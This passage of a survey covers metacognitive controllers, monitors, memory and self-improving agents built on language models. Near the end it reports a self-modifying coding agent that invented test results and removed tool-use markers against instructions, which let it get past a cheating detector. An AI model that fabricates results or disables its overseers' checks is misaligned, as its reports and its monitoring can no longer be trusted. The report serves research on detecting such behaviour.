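2. It solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a short reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, up to a limit of four attempts.
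4. For each new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, along with an instruction to try a different method. It doesn't see its earlier working, which might lead it into the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate judge reads them in random order and picks one. The judge can't see the ratings or write a new answer.

The classifier learned from 100 problems with known answers, so it could correct for differences between the model's ratings and its actual accuracy. The judge doesn't receive the ratings because they hardly vary between attempts at the same problem, with a typical standard deviation of 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 across problems. Confidence can therefore help identify which problems need more work, but it is little help in choosing the best attempt.

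On 1,859 expert-level science, programming and visual questions, the controller raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78, or about $5.70 for each extra right answer. Self-Refine, which repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer, reached 52.4% at $0.45. Making four attempts at every question and combining them reached 53.7% at $1.42. These costs are rough. For example, Self-Refine supposedly cost less than a single attempt on the expert-level science questions.

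Nearly all of the gain came from problems where the model's confidence in its first answer was low or medium. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when confidence was low and from 36% to 55% when it was medium, but fell from 67% to 64% when it was high.

It is less clear whether the ratings caused the gain. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full controller scored 47.0%, and retrying at random the same number of times scored 45.7%. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings did help the controller decide when to stop. Of the first answers it accepted, 76.7% were right, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random.

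Cao and colleagues ran the whole system only on Sonnet 4.6, the one model whose ratings passed all their tests of sensitivity and calibration. Six of the other eight models could rank their answers, but their ratings were badly calibrated. GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.87 and a calibration error of 0.41, which a fitted classifier reduced to 0.06. Fitting can't help much when the ratings contain little information. Gemma 4's ratings before solving, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.53.

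### A small model that supervises a larger one

Cao and colleagues' controller acts after the model has finished its answer, whereas the system in *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model is still reasoning. A reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters does the object-level work, and an ordinary model with 1.5 or 3 billion acts as the meta level.

The small model starts by listing the problem's known information, goal and constraints. It also rates the difficulty, which determines the style of reasoning and the budget. The large model then starts work. After every five paragraphs, the software counts words and symbols that indicate calculation, such as "let", "therefore" and the equals sign, and words that indicate hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe". If calculation terms make up more than 0.6% of the passage, the small model looks for factual errors.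 If hesitation words make up more than 0.3%, it looks for problems such as going in circles. It also runs a full check if more than five passages go by without one.

When the small model finds an error, the software inserts the small model's advice into the large model's output, and the large model continues from there. When the budget runs out, the software inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished, which forces the large model to answer.

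With the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 87.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 87.4% to 89.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The amount of text fell by 31% and 24%, respectively. The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.3%" is much less informative because it compares 70% with the 55% scored by the weakest rival method on a single benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems.

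Dong and colleagues also removed each stage in turn, using the 14-billion-parameter model and the smaller supervisor. Removing the checks during reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on school mathematics and 0.7 on competition mathematics, and made the text about 5% shorter. Removing either the planning stage or the forced ending hardly changed accuracy but made the text longer. So the savings in length came from planning and stopping, while the checks added a little text and improved accuracy slightly.

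Dong and colleagues call the word counts an anomaly trigger, but the thresholds are very low. Two equals signs in a 200-word passage would exceed the first one. Most mathematical passages probably contain at least that many, so the system may come closer to checking at every step than the name suggests.

### A search agent with a fast and a slow monitor

A search agent answers difficult questions by repeatedly searching, reading and reasoning. Its uncertainty is harder to interpret because it should be unsure when the pages it finds disagree. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the agent's uncertainty with the uncertainty of the evidence.

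Their fast monitor runs at every step. It groups the top five search results by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread among the groups. Five pages with the same message give an entropy of 0. It also calculates the average entropy of the model's word choices as it reasons. The mismatch at step $t$ is

$$\varepsilon_t=\text{RE}_t-(a\,\text{SE}_t+b)$$

where $\text{RE}_t$ is the entropy of the reasoning, $\text{SE}_t$ is the entropy of the search results, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to steps in earlier successful runs. The monitor flags a step if the mismatch is more than two standard deviations from zero in either direction. Suppose the purchasing agent searches for the number of boxes in supplier B's case. It could trip the monitor by dithering when every page says six, or by settling on ten without hesitation when the pages say six, ten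 and twelve.

A flagged step goes to the slow monitor, which searches a memory built from 500 past runs and retrieves two similar steps from successful runs and two from failed ones. A critic model reads these alongside the current step, decides whether there is an error, and if so writes a suggestion for the agent's next step.

Across four benchmarks, the two monitors raised the average score of the Tongyi-DeepResearch agent from 57.0% to 63.2%. A critic that ran at every step, without the past cases, raised it to 58.6%. Two other agents showed the same pattern. The every-step critic increased running time by 12% to 22%, compared with 3% to 7% for the two monitors.

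Results on one benchmark, using 100 questions, help separate the effect of the trigger from that of the past cases:

| Agent | No monitor | Critic at every step | Two monitors without past cases | Two monitors with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 51% | 55% | 53% | 62% |
| MiroThinker | 21% | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5% | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Without the past cases, checking only the flagged steps was about as accurate as checking every step. The trigger seems to save time, while most of the extra accuracy seems to come from the cases. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, wrote the lessons in those cases, so the agents may have benefited partly from its advice. Sun and colleagues also had two people judge each suggestion, and both found it reasonable only 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the agent and benchmark.

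### Stopping once the reasoning is sufficient

Controllers can also save effort by ending reasoning early. As the experiments with probes showed, a model's answer is often fixed well before it stops writing. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) noticed that the earliest point at which a model could answer correctly often came just before a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". They use these words as cues to check whether the model can stop.

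When a cue appears, the system shows the model the question and its reasoning so far, and asks it to score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The model reads the reasoning as if someone else had written it. If the score reaches the threshold, the system ends the reasoning and the model answers. Otherwise, the model keeps reasoning. The system ignores any cue within 64 tokens (words or word fragments) of the last check.

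On five mathematics and science benchmarks, this shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 28.9% to 34.9% and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Skipping the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. The threshold had to be 100, the top of the scale, because lower thresholds ended the reasoning too soon and lowered accuracy.

A method that shortens a model's text can still slow its answer. On one set of competition problems, an earlier method, DEER, cut the text by 31% but raised the time per problem from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds. DEER stops at each cue to produce a trial answer and measure the model's confidence in it. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 6.2 seconds. They found that checking more often than every 64 tokens added time, while checking less often missed good stopping points.

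Other researchers avoid asking the model. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a stopping rule on examples of reasoning cut off where the final answer first appears. It reports more than halving the time a model takes. *NEAT* (2026) monitors particular neurons, which requires access to the model's internals. According to Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues train models to estimate the value of further reasoning before they begin.

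### When to reflect during a task

A low-confidence trigger takes little compute but misses mistakes made with high confidence. An anomaly trigger can catch some of these if they affect what it measures. Checking every step avoids both problems, but it takes the most compute and gives the critic more chances to flag good work as wrong. A check every few steps doesn't depend on any warning sign, which is presumably why Dong and colleagues included one as a backup.

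Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, tested fixed checkpoints in agents that plan trips and shopping. Their method adds four prompts to an ordinary agent:

- Before using any tool, the agent writes a plan that includes what might go wrong.
- After every three rounds of tool calls, it considers whether the last result was what it expected, which steps remain, and whether to change its approach.
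- When a tool call fails, it must work out why and try something completely different. This can happen at most three times.
- Before its final answer, it checks the answer against every requirement in the request.

They chose three rounds as a compromise, often enough to catch problems early without slowing the agent down with "excessive self-reflection".

On 120 travel-planning tasks, all five models tested did better with the prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 35.2% to 53.7%, and the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 86.0% to 89.3%. For each task solved, the prompts added about a quarter as many tokens as a method in which the agent criticises its finished plan and starts again.

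Removing the regular checkpoints lowered the average score the least, by 4.2 points, compared with 10.8 for the response to failed calls, 11.4 for the plan and 13.3 for the final check. Zhang and colleagues found 27 failed trips in which the plan contradicted something the agent had looked up. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the right value but written the wrong one while putting the final plan together. The models did almost no reasoning at that point. They had used their thinking time at the start, and a larger thinking budget didn't help.

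For these tasks, then, checking just before committing to an answer was more useful than checking at regular intervals. The prompts also seem to depend on one another, and an incomplete set can do worse than none. With any one of the other three removed, Opus 4.6 scored between 76% and 78%, compared with 86.0% with no added prompts.

### One decision by the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent's rule, to hold any order below 80% confidence, ignores what a mistake would cost, which a better controller would consider. Forty boxes of gloves cost $360 from supplier A. If supplier B's cases contain ten boxes each, four cases will provide all forty for $280. If they contain six, the agent will receive only 24 boxes and have to buy the other 16 from A, for a total of $424. Suppose that emailing B and waiting a day costs the company $10.

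With a probability $p$ that a case holds ten boxes, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | At $p=0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order from A now | $360 | $360.00 |
| Order from B now | $280p+424(1-p)$ | $344.80 |
| Ask B, then order | $280p+360(1-p)+10$ | $326.00 |

If the agent is 55% confident that B is cheaper, it should ask, because the email is worthwhile at any probability between 12.5% and about 84%. Below that range, the agent should order from A because B is too unlikely to be cheaper. Above it, the agent should order from B and accept the small risk of being wrong.

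Before sending the email, the agent could try something cheaper. Rereading B's page costs almost nothing but can't reveal a case size that the page doesn't list. Checking the manufacturer's website might cost 20 cents. If the site had even a one in ten chance of listing the case size, checking it would save $1 on average by avoiding the email, so the agent should check there first. The agent also needs a rule for when to stop waiting for a reply. If B never replies, ordering from B is still about $15 cheaper on average than ordering from A.

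This calculation depends on whether the 55% is right. If the agent had estimated 95% instead, asking would seem to be worth only $3.20, and it would order from B immediately. But if only 79% of such judgments in the company's records were correct, asking would be worth $13.44, and the agent should send the email. Cao and colleagues' classifier makes this kind of correction.

The same calculation applies to asking a person at the company, with that person's time replacing the $10. Liu and colleagues describe a system by Yang and colleagues in which a learned policy decides when an agent should consult a human expert.

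### How these controllers fail

A threshold that works for one kind of task can be wrong for another. If the company needed 400 boxes, the possible loss would be ten times as large, and the agent should ask B unless it was at least 98% sure. Confidence may also be less informative in a new subject, as it was for science questions in the small models that Cacioli tested. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier fitted to 100 problems may not work as well on different ones, and they didn't test it on agents' tasks.

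Changing the model can cause the same problem. Zhang and colleagues examined SE-Agent, an earlier method that criticises and rewrites an agent's whole run. The share of flagged errors that were real fell from 99% with weak models to as low as 49% with stronger ones. On Claude Opus 4.6, 40 of SE-Agent's 95 mistaken corrections made the result worse. The same arithmetic makes revision harder to justify for a more accurate model.

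A monitor can also make the same errors as the agent, as happened when small models checked their own mathematics. In Cao and colleagues' test, about a third of the high-confidence first answers were wrong, and the controller did not improve those answers.

*PIVOT* suggests how much an agent's ability to detect its own errors matters. On the shopping tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 50.8% with no added prompts and 55.8% when it judged which requirements its plan had missed. When the benchmark's checker identified the missed requirements, without saying how to fix them, Opus completed 98.3%. (The paper's headline improvement of about 94% comes from this case.) The agent could fix nearly all of its errors once they were identified, so its main weakness was in detecting them.

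Using a different model as the monitor may help, but that model can add its own mistakes. Dong and colleagues' supervisor is much smaller than the model it advises, and the software inserts its advice whether or not that advice is right.

Finally, a controller can take more time or money than it saves. With DEER, the model wrote less but took longer. Making four attempts at every question cost nearly five times as much as making one, and still scored lower than the selective retries of Cao and colleagues' controller. Even that controller may not be worth using if an extra right answer is worth less than $5.70.

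### A layer that watches the whole run

Most of these systems judge a single answer, passage or search step. An agent can pass every check and still do badly overall. The purchasing agent might place 30 small orders, each after a sensible email, and take a month to finish a job that should take an afternoon.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that most agents lack a layer that follows the whole run and intervenes when it is going wrong. Agents typically have components for planning, memory, tools and control flow (deciding what happens next). Loops of reflection and retrying come closest to the missing layer, but they usually revise one answer and leave the rest of the run unchanged.

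They propose measuring this ability separately from an agent's success rate. A tester would give the agent problems of varying difficulty, including some with no solution, and see whether it predicts its own performance, adjusts its effort and notices that it is failing. They expect agents with the same success rate to differ on these tests, and they expect the differences to predict how each agent will fail in use. They leave the experiments to future work.

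Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, reach a similar conclusion from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. They argue that an agent must monitor its own reasoning because feedback from its surroundings can't correct some failures, such as repeating the same action, misjudging its confidence or wandering from the task. This claim is too strong, because a simple rule in Reflexion's scaffold caught repeated actions, and a company can discover poor calibration by comparing its agent's confidence with how the orders turned out. But an agent that only reacts to its latest result won't write that rule or make that comparison, so someone else has to.

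*PIVOT* gives the argument some support. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent could repair each step of a trip plan and still exceed the total budget, so they check the finished plan as a whole. That check was their most valuable component, but it is only a prompt, so monitoring the whole run may not require a new layer of software.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish a fast loop, which keeps an agent working towards its goal, from a slow loop, which revises the goal or refers it to a person when the fast loop keeps failing. The controllers in this section are all part of the fast loop. They can help the purchasing agent buy 40 boxes of gloves at a good price, but none would lead it to ask whether the company still needs the gloves.

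## Can an agent learn from reviewing its past tasks?

Suppose the purchasing agent asks supplier B about its cases, learns that each one holds six boxes, and orders from A. A month later, the stockroom needs gloves again. The language model retains nothing from the first order, so unless the scaffold saved something, the agent will probably guess ten boxes per case again.

An agent that reviews its finished work can store what it learns in four places:

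- in notes that the scaffold adds to later prompts, such as "supplier B's cases hold six boxes"
- in its standing instructions, such as a rule to confirm case sizes before comparing prices
- in the scaffold's code, which could refuse to compare two prices until both have a unit size
- in the model's weights, by training the model on transcripts of orders that went well

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a change deeper in the system affects more decisions and is harder to trace or undo. For example, removing one bad lesson from a retrained model is harder than deleting a bad note. They say an agent has learned only if it later uses a stored lesson and does better on new tasks than an unchanged copy of itself with the same budget. They find that most evaluations still measure performance only on individual tasks.

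### Notes from experience

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to control 25 characters in a simulated town. The scaffold recorded what each character observed, and the model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. When the ratings of a character's recent memories added up to more than 150, the character stopped to reflect, which happened two or three times per simulated day.

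To reflect, the model read the character's 100 most recent memories and wrote three questions that could be answered from them. It then looked up memories relevant to each question and drew conclusions, for instance that one character was devoted to his research. The conclusions were added to the record as new memories, which could affect the character's plans and later reflections.

Ordinary events trigger this kind of reflection once they build up past the threshold, so it doesn't need a failure or a fixed time. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* contrasts it with Reflexion, whose notes help with another attempt at the same task. The evidence for it is limited. People who read interviews with the characters found them more believable with reflection than without, but being believable doesn't necessarily make a character good at any task.

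Didolkar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics in *Metacognitive Reuse*. After a model solves a problem, it reviews its working and turns steps that are likely to recur into short named instructions, or "behaviors". One might explain how to count the members of overlapping groups without counting anyone twice. The instructions go into a "behavior handbook", and the scaffold adds the relevant entries to the prompt for each new problem. Because the model didn't have to work out the methods again, its reasoning was up to 46% shorter, with equal or better accuracy. Didolkar and colleagues also trained models on solutions written with the handbook's help, so that the models would learn the behaviors in their weights instead of reading them in the prompt.

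### Rewriting the instructions

GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites an AI system's prompts. It runs the system on a few tasks, then gives a language model the transcripts and any feedback, such as error messages. The model works out what went wrong and rewrites a prompt. If the new version scores higher on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next version to rewrite from those in the pool that did best on at least one task, so a version that solves one difficult task can still be picked despite a low average score.

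GEPA beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by up to 20 percentage points, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at tasks. This is likely because a transcript can show where an attempt went wrong, while reinforcement learning reduces the attempt to a score.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), also from 2025, keeps a growing list of short lessons. A model attempts a task, a second role extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third adds them to the list or edits existing entries. ACE makes small edits because its developers had seen accuracy fall after a model rewrote all its notes at once. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no notes.

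### Dreaming

An agent can also do this work while nobody is waiting for an answer. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin and colleagues had models study material before seeing the question and write down inferences that might be useful. On adapted mathematics problems, the models then needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. The preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material.

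Sleep-time compute prepares for future questions, whereas Dreaming reviews past work between sessions. Anthropic launched Dreaming for its agent service in May 2026. Agents on the service write notes to a memory store as they work. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, the store fills up over many sessions with duplicates, contradictions and out-of-date entries.

A dream uses one existing memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. A Claude model reorganises a copy of the store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it finds in the transcripts. The developer can tell the model what to focus on, but asking it to change a particular sentence generally has no effect. A dream takes minutes to a few hours and costs the ordinary rate for the text processed, so the price rises roughly in line with the number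 and length of the transcripts.

The original store stays unchanged. When the dream finishes, the developer can discard the new store or attach it to future sessions, either with the old one or in its place. The developer can also watch the dream as it runs and read its transcript afterwards. Anthropic offers a choice between updating memory automatically and having someone review the changes first. It describes dreaming as "a scheduled process", but the documentation shows developers starting each dream with a request, so the schedule may come from their own software.

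A dream could combine 30 of the purchasing agent's notes about gloves into one and identify case sizes as the problem in several orders. It could also make a mistake more permanent. Suppose one note gives six boxes per case, from supplier B's email, and a later note gives ten, from a careless guess. Keeping the latest value would keep the guess and remove the contradiction that might have alerted someone. The dreaming model could use the transcripts to trace both numbers to their sources, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often it gets such cases right. The documented process leaves it to the developer to test whether agents do better with the new store than with the old one.

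The main evidence that dreaming helps comes from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. According to Anthropic, completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold with dreaming, as its agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. Anthropic doesn't report the starting rate, the number of tasks or what counted as completion. It also doesn't say whether the agents had ordinary memory before dreaming was added, or whether the test repeated tasks from the transcripts.

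If the completion rate is the share of tasks that the agents finished, it can't exceed 100%, so the sixfold rise must have started at or below about 17%, with the agents failing at least five tasks in six. A few recurring obstacles, such as a file type that the agent couldn't open, could cause that many failures, and one good note could remove each obstacle. An agent that already finishes 80% of its tasks can't improve by nearly as large a factor.

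### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system rewrites the scaffold of a coding agent, runs the new version on programming tasks, and uses the scores to choose which versions to build on.

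The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then more if it does well enough.
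5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system picks parents at random, with a weight for each agent of

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that the agent solved and $n$ is its number of working children. An agent that scores 60% and has three children gets a weight of 0.18, while one that scores 50% and has none gets 0.5. The weaker agent is almost three times as likely to be the next parent, because the system has explored it less.

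Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful change let the agent replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Another made it try again if it had changed only the tests and not the program. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

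Zhang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the system, on subsets of each benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. The starting agent made all the modifications and never got better at making them, yet the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore didn't require the agent to get better at making modifications. Keeping an archive mattered more. Without one, the system always built on the latest working agent, so a change that made the agent worse also made later improvements harder. Comparing the third row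 with the full system isn't quite fair, since the full system's run cost about twice as much.

The new scaffold also worked with other models, but the gains varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. These models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer ones need less elaborate scaffolds on such tests.

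### Better evidence for each change

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which came soon afterwards, changed how the system picks a parent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, since an agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point. Live-SWE-Agent, as described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task instead of in a separate round of improvement.

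The Darwin and Huxley systems base each change on a single failed attempt, which can mislead. If the purchasing agent overpaid once, the cause could be a bad habit or an odd web page. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring weakness. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the differences suggest what to change.

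Liu and colleagues ran their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each system got 200 task attempts and 24 rounds of changes.

| Benchmark (60-task subset) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

The Mendel runs took 40 hours on Polyglot and 96 hours on SWE-bench, using eight high-end graphics processors. The five-point lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks. The lead on Polyglot is larger, but one of Liu and colleagues' tests suggests that results vary a lot between runs. When they removed the comparison between agents and kept the one between tasks, the system scored 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison. The researchers report few repeated runs because of the expense.

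An agent can also learn habits that help only on the benchmark it was developed on. Liu and colleagues tested the scaffolds developed on Polyglot against SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems from larger programs. The starting scaffold solved 16.7% of them, the Huxley scaffold 13.3% and the Mendel scaffold 26.7%. The Huxley scaffold had gained 27 points on Polyglot but did no better than the starting scaffold on SWE-bench Pro.

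### Changing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for diagnosing failures and choosing improvements, and the agent couldn't change it. This works in programming because modifying an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

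In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself. It can change prompts, tools, memory and the order of steps, but not the underlying model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

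One test was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tasks the systems had not used during development.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
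| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the starting meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on the paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was just learning the right one. Hyperagents clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent, but that meta agent was deliberately simple, so it was a weak example of a procedure designed by people. The stronger example, the Darwin Gödel Machine after people had adapted it to these tasks, had results that weren't significantly different from those of hyperagents. On Polyglot, hyperagents reached 26.7%, slightly below the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

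Some of the changes that hyperagents made to themselves look like metacognition applied to learning. One wrote code to record the scores of successive versions and calculate whether they were improving. It also kept notes on which versions had worked and why. In one case, it noted that version 64 had judged 61% of papers correctly, but that a later change had over-corrected. The resulting version accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. The next change made the criteria for rejection stricter.

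To test whether such habits carry over to other work, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these two tasks to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent. The median score rose by 0.63 with the transferred meta agents but didn't rise with the starting one. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the whole benefit, so the gain came from a better way of making improvements.

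The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, which isn't a significant difference. Experience from the earlier tasks seems to have sped up learning without clearly raising the final score. Zhang and colleagues credit the progress tracking and the notes for the transfer, but they didn't test this by removing those features. A run of 100 rounds on the first two tasks used about 84 million tokens.

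### Should an agent manage its own learning?

Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that lasting improvement requires agents to manage their own learning. They call metacognition intrinsic when the agent decides what and how to learn and judges whether its learning is working, and extrinsic when a procedure fixed by people does this.

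They expect fixed procedures to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the procedure. A method that suits mathematics, for example, doesn't suit controlling a robot. And training a model on answers it has judged correct stops helping once its ability to produce answers exceeds its ability to judge them.

Liu and van der Schaar base their case on a comparison of three systems. STaR (2022) trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a right answer, but people decide everything else about the process. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays *Minecraft*, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum, but its method of learning each skill is fixed. Liu and van der Schaar think the characters in *Generative Agents* go further, because they reflect on their experience and change their plans.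 But the three systems do such different things that comparing them can't isolate the effect of intrinsic metacognition, and Liu and van der Schaar say the idea still needs systematic study.

Results from self-modifying agents partly support their argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure failed completely when the tasks changed, as they predicted, while hyperagents adapted without help. But people could also fix the problem by rewriting the procedure for the new tasks, and this worked about as well. The Mendel Gödel Machine made large gains with a procedure that people designed and the agent couldn't change. An agent that manages its own learning could save people from redesigning the procedure for each kind of task, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that self-improvement requires this ability.

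None of these systems manages its learning entirely by itself. People chose the tests and the scoring in every case, and the score determined which changes the system was likely to build on. Liu and van der Schaar suggest that people and agents share the work, because they think an agent left alone could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. One arrangement is for people to set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, which is roughly how Hyperagents already work.

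### When the lessons are bad

Agents often draw the wrong lesson from a past task. After one bad order, the purchasing agent might note that supplier B is always more expensive, when in fact B just sells gloves in small cases. It would then avoid B for paper towels too. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent can draw too general a lesson even from a successful task, and that a failed task may still contain a correct diagnosis.

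A bad note can also produce more bad notes. In a 2025 study of agents' memory, Zidi Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to copy what they did in similar past tasks, including the mistakes. If the scaffold saves the result, the mistake is in memory twice. Saving only records of successful tasks limits this, but it requires a reliable way to tell which tasks succeeded.

Feedback made a clear difference to ACE. On a test of labelling financial data, a model scored 70.7% without lessons. When it wrote lessons as it went and could check its answers against the correct ones, it scored 76.7%. Without the correct answers, its lessons lowered the score to 67.3%. On a second financial test, the lessons helped even without the correct answers, so poor feedback doesn't always make them harmful. The pattern still resembles that of self-correction, which often failed when the model had no external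 feedback.

Lessons can also be useless without lowering the success rate. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task several times and measured how much text they used, since an agent that has learned something should need less. GenericAgent and OpenClaw had broadly similar success rates, between 85% and 96.7%. GenericAgent's text use fell by about 68% over the repetitions. OpenClaw's barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came in between. Repeating an identical task is about the easiest test of learning, so OpenClaw's result is a bad sign. GenericAgent's result is only modestly encouraging, because the agent might have saved a solution that works only for that task.

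Testing every change before adopting it would catch many bad lessons, but the agent may then learn to satisfy the test. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different problem. Their coding agent sometimes reported running a program's tests when it had not, and invented the results. To detect this, they made the scaffold insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the tool use was made up.

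One new version got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the agent was still inventing results. Zhang and colleagues discovered this by reading the changes. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents because cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Another version reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

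## How does a scheduled reflective governance routine differ from metacognition?

The purchasing agent can check a price, retry a calculation and remember the size of a case without ever considering whether the company still needs gloves. A scheduled reflective governance routine sets time aside for questions like that. The name describes a kind of practice and isn't an established term, so other people could reasonably draw its boundaries elsewhere. Here it means a review with five features:

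- A date or interval starts it, such as the last working day of the month or every hundredth order.
- It examines the agent's goals, rules, permissions and patterns of conduct.
- A known party conducts it, which could be the agent, a second model, a person or some combination of them.
- It produces a written record and a list of proposed changes.
- Each proposed change has to pass an approval gate, an automatic or human check, before it takes effect. The company decides in advance who or what may approve changes.

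A scheduled reflective governance routine needs more than regular timing. The agents in *PIVOT* paused after every three rounds of tool calls, but only to consider their current task. Anthropic's Dreaming covers many sessions at once, but it reorganises an agent's memory without changing its goals or permissions.

Metacognitive controllers usually treat the goal as fixed. The value-of-computation formula does too, comparing actions using $U(a)$, the program's estimate of how good action $a$ is. With a suitable $U$, an agent can work out whether another minute of comparing prices is worthwhile, but it can't use the same $U$ to decide whether to spend an hour asking if low prices are the right aim, because that would call $U$ itself into question. Somebody has to supply a broader measure, such as the company's interests, or schedule a date for the agent to stop and reconsider.

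### PPRGS, a proposal for scheduled self-questioning

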